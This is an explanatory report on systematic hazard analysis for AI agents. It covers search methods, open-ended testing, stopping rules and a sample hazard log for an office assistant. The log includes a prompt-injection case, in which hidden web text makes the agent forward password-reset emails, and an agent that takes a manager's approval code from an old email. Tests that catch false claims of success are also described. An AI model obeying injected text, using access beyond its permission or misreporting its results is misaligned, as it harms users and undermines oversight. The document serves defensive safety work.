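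None of those three systems was an agent. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted STPA to a calendar agent with three tools, which list events, change events and send email. In their example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The agent moves a meeting to make room and discloses the appointment in its email to colleagues. The example involves no attacker, and each tool works as intended.

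Doshi and colleagues asked what each person valued and arrived at a rule that emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it. They tested the rule on a simplified mathematical model of the agent. Their software quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data when the model lacked the rule, but found none within the limits of its search once the rule was added. They had not yet built the rule into a working agent.

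### Access and three searches

A procedure for a frontier model would start with a statement of what the model can reach, including its tools, accounts and computing power, and the other AI systems it can contact. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, considers most of these when selecting risks. The calendar agent's three tools are a small example of what the statement would cover. The developer would have to describe the widest access it expects integrators to provide, much as a robot maker states an arm's maximum space.

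Without such a statement, the developer may test the wrong thing. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that assessments during development may not show how people could misuse a model once it is part of an agent, for example by giving it a series of harmless-looking tasks.

The statement should also cover access that an agent could gain for itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this as a hazard and recommends giving agents only the permissions a task requires. The office assistant has no payment tool, but it can read password-reset emails, which could let it into accounts that allow payments.

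The team would then search for hazards three times, each time from a different starting point. A search by harm works backwards from losses, as in STPA or the approach that Barrett and colleagues recommend for catastrophic risks.

A search by actor identifies who might cause the harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, distinguishes misuse by the deploying company, the user and third parties. Under its coding rules, researchers do not judge whether a misuse was reasonably foreseeable, because that is a legal question. A developer has to make that judgement when deciding what to design against. It also has to add the AI agent itself to the list of actors.

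*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) suggests searching by ability, taking one at a time and imagining it at its maximum while everything else stays the same. The team asks what harm could follow if the model used the ability very well, or if it used it badly. An assistant that writes persuasive email could help a fraudster, while one that writes carelessly could promise a customer a refund that the company doesn't owe. The same method applies to areas of knowledge, such as biology, and to forms of access.

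These searches will find some of the same hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let their categories overlap, because real risks don't stay within one. Their workbook guides assessors through a sample of the possible harms instead of a complete list.

### Testing for unlisted hazards

All three searches depend on what the team can imagine, so the procedure also needs open-ended testing, in which testers look for hazards that nobody has listed. METR's example framework includes such testing, but companies' versions can be narrow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 7 per cent for identifying unknown risks. That company's testers could look for unexpected problems, but only within fixed categories such as harmful or biased outputs. To improve its score, the company would have to commit to looking for new kinds of risk and specify the method,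 resources and expertise.

Testers can also learn more from each run by recording side effects. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes tests that plant a temptation in an agent's surroundings. In one type, the user sets a requirement and a record from somebody else contradicts it. In another, the agent reads about an app that it can change, though the user hasn't given it permission to. The researchers also check every run for irreversible effects outside the task, false claims of success, and stopping without telling the user.

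These checks still look for known types of behaviour. A developer could also require testers to report anything that surprises them, even if it is unrelated to the risk they are testing. Somebody outside the test team would then decide whether to add it to the hazard log.

Each serious hazard needs at least one testable scenario. *Simulation-Based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (2025), a study of automated driving, recommends describing how someone could misuse the system, what would follow and how likely it is, and then evaluating whether the safeguards would work. It advises covering mistakes as well as deliberate violations.

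### When to repeat the search and when to stop

Rismani and colleagues recommend updating an analysis after significant changes to the system, new research findings, unexpected failures and near misses. For a frontier model, significant changes would include retraining, a new tool, a wider group of users and the removal of a safeguard. METR uses fixed points during development and deployment to trigger either a light or a full evaluation, and reassesses the whole framework at least once a year.

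A full search after every small update would take too long. Instead, a team could record in each log entry what would make it out of date. When adding a tool, the team could then check those conditions and reopen only the affected entries, though it would still have to search for hazards that the new tool creates.

Outsiders should challenge the list before the developer relies on it. In the 2022 interviews, one AI ethicist at a company said their team had blind spots and was imposing an American view on products for the whole world. In METR's example framework, the developer uses independent assessors and publishes its reasons for including or excluding each risk it considered.

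Rules for when to stop searching for hazards are less developed. FMEA and HAZOP teams can stop when they have worked through every item in their tables, but finishing the tables doesn't show that they have found every hazard. For STPA, Rismani and colleagues suggest having several deliberately diverse analysts compare their lists. The overlap between the lists can also provide a rough stopping rule through capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate fish populations.

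Suppose one team finds 60 hazards and another, working separately, finds 50, of which 40 are on both lists. The second team found 40 of the first team's 60, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of all the hazards, there are about 75:

estimated total = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75

Together the teams found 70 hazards, so they probably missed about five. A developer could decide beforehand to keep searching until the estimated share of missed hazards was below, say, 5 per cent and a fixed period of open-ended testing had revealed no new severe hazard.

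This method fails if the teams aren't independent. If both had read the same published lists, they might share 48 hazards instead of 40. They would then have found 62 different hazards between them out of an estimated 62.5, and the search would look almost complete. At least one team should therefore start without those lists. Like the Good–Turing estimate, this one ignores severity, so a developer should treat it more as a reason to continue searching than as proof that it can stop.

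### Five entries for an office assistant

The Codex team's log had columns for the source of each hazard, its description, trigger, effects and rating, the planned controls, their effect on the rating, and how to verify them. The shortened log below keeps the most important of these and adds columns for who misuses the agent and when to reopen the entry. The ratings are invented but use the Codex scale.

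| What happens | Who misuses the agent | Rating | Control | Rating with control | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user approves forty drafts unread, and one tells colleagues about his hospital appointment | The user, in good faith | 3B | Leave out private details unless the user adds them | 3D | The agent gains access to staff records |
| A user going on holiday tells the agent to deal with everything, and it accepts a supplier's bad offer | The user, in good faith | 3C | Let the agent draft acceptances but not send them | 3E | An integrator allows automatic acceptance |
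| A gang has the agent look up 5,000 employees and send each a fake request from their boss | The user, as a crime | 2B | Limit messages to strangers and watch for mass mailing | 2D | The limit rises or banned users return |
| Hidden text on a web page makes the agent forward password-reset emails to a stranger | A third party, as a crime | 2C | Block forwarding of these emails, whatever the agent has read | 2E | A tester gets past the block |
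| A booking form requires a manager's approval code, so the agent takes one from an old email | Nobody | 3C | Show the agent only the emails that the task requires | 3D | A new model is more persistent |

On the Codex scale, 2B is unacceptable, and 2C, 2D, 3B and 3C are undesirable, so senior managers must decide whether to accept the risk. The other ratings in the table are acceptable after a management review. With the controls in place, only the gang's fraud still needs a decision from senior managers.

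No single search is likely to find all five. The team would find the hospital appointment by using the guide words "as well as", the holiday by using ISO's "path of least resistance", the gang by starting from fraud, and the hidden text by asking what a third party could do. They could easily miss the approval code until a tester sees an agent use access that nobody meant it to have.

The column for who misuses the agent matters because some existing categories combine cases that need different controls. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 records of AI agent failures, uses ten categories from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. The "rogue agents" category covers both agents that act outside their authorised scope and agents that an adversary operates, so the approval code case and the gang's fraud could both fall under it. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*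 (2025) lists fraud as a hazard, but the three ways it gives for an agent to fail are poor performance, manipulation by outsiders, and faulty tools or resources. A gang that gives orders to a working agent doesn't fit any of them well.

The registry is also the closest existing model for a public hazard log, although it records known failures, and a hazard log would include harms that haven't happened. A developer could publish the entry about password resets without the hidden text that worked in its tests. If the developer dated each entry, outsiders could check a year later how many new incidents the log had covered. This would provide some of the validation that earlier trials lacked.

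### Alternatives to a broad search

Some researchers would limit a system's use before searching for hazards. Khlaaf proposes an operating envelope, and Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one task because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent that can do anything. This is good advice for products, since most of the controls in the table depend on somebody having decided what the assistant is for. It helps less with the gang, which can move to a product with fewer limits or use the model directly.

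The developer should pass its log on to integrators, who know which tools they have connected. They would add their own entries and report any that apply to the model in general. This would be better than leaving the whole search to integrators. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build products with AI agents, found that these builders lacked mature assessment methods and reliable controls. They often reduced risk by limiting the features that made the product an agent, such as its autonomy and use of tools. An integrator would also see the approval-code problem only in its own product, while the developer might see it in hundreds.

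Other work examines one risk in depth. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out an argument that a model's safeguards keep the risk of one hypothetical large-scale harm below a threshold, and divides that argument into claims that a developer can test. Wisakanto and colleagues object that assessors may choose a conveniently narrow setting, and that one false claim can undermine the whole argument. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. A developer can do both, starting with the broad search, which is fairly quick. Each text-to-image analysis took 10 to 12 hours, so one person could complete about three in a working week.

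The remaining alternative is to use ability thresholds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes testing models on tasks that closely track the abilities needed for severe harm. If a model does badly, the developer has evidence that it can't contribute to that harm, however inventive its users are. This could save a great deal of work on weapons, where a few difficult steps may limit what an attacker can do. It would not help with the hospital appointment or holiday cases, because even a weak model can send an unwise email. In the approval-code case, the ability to search old messages is part of what makes the assistant useful, and the hazard comes from its tendency to use what it finds there.
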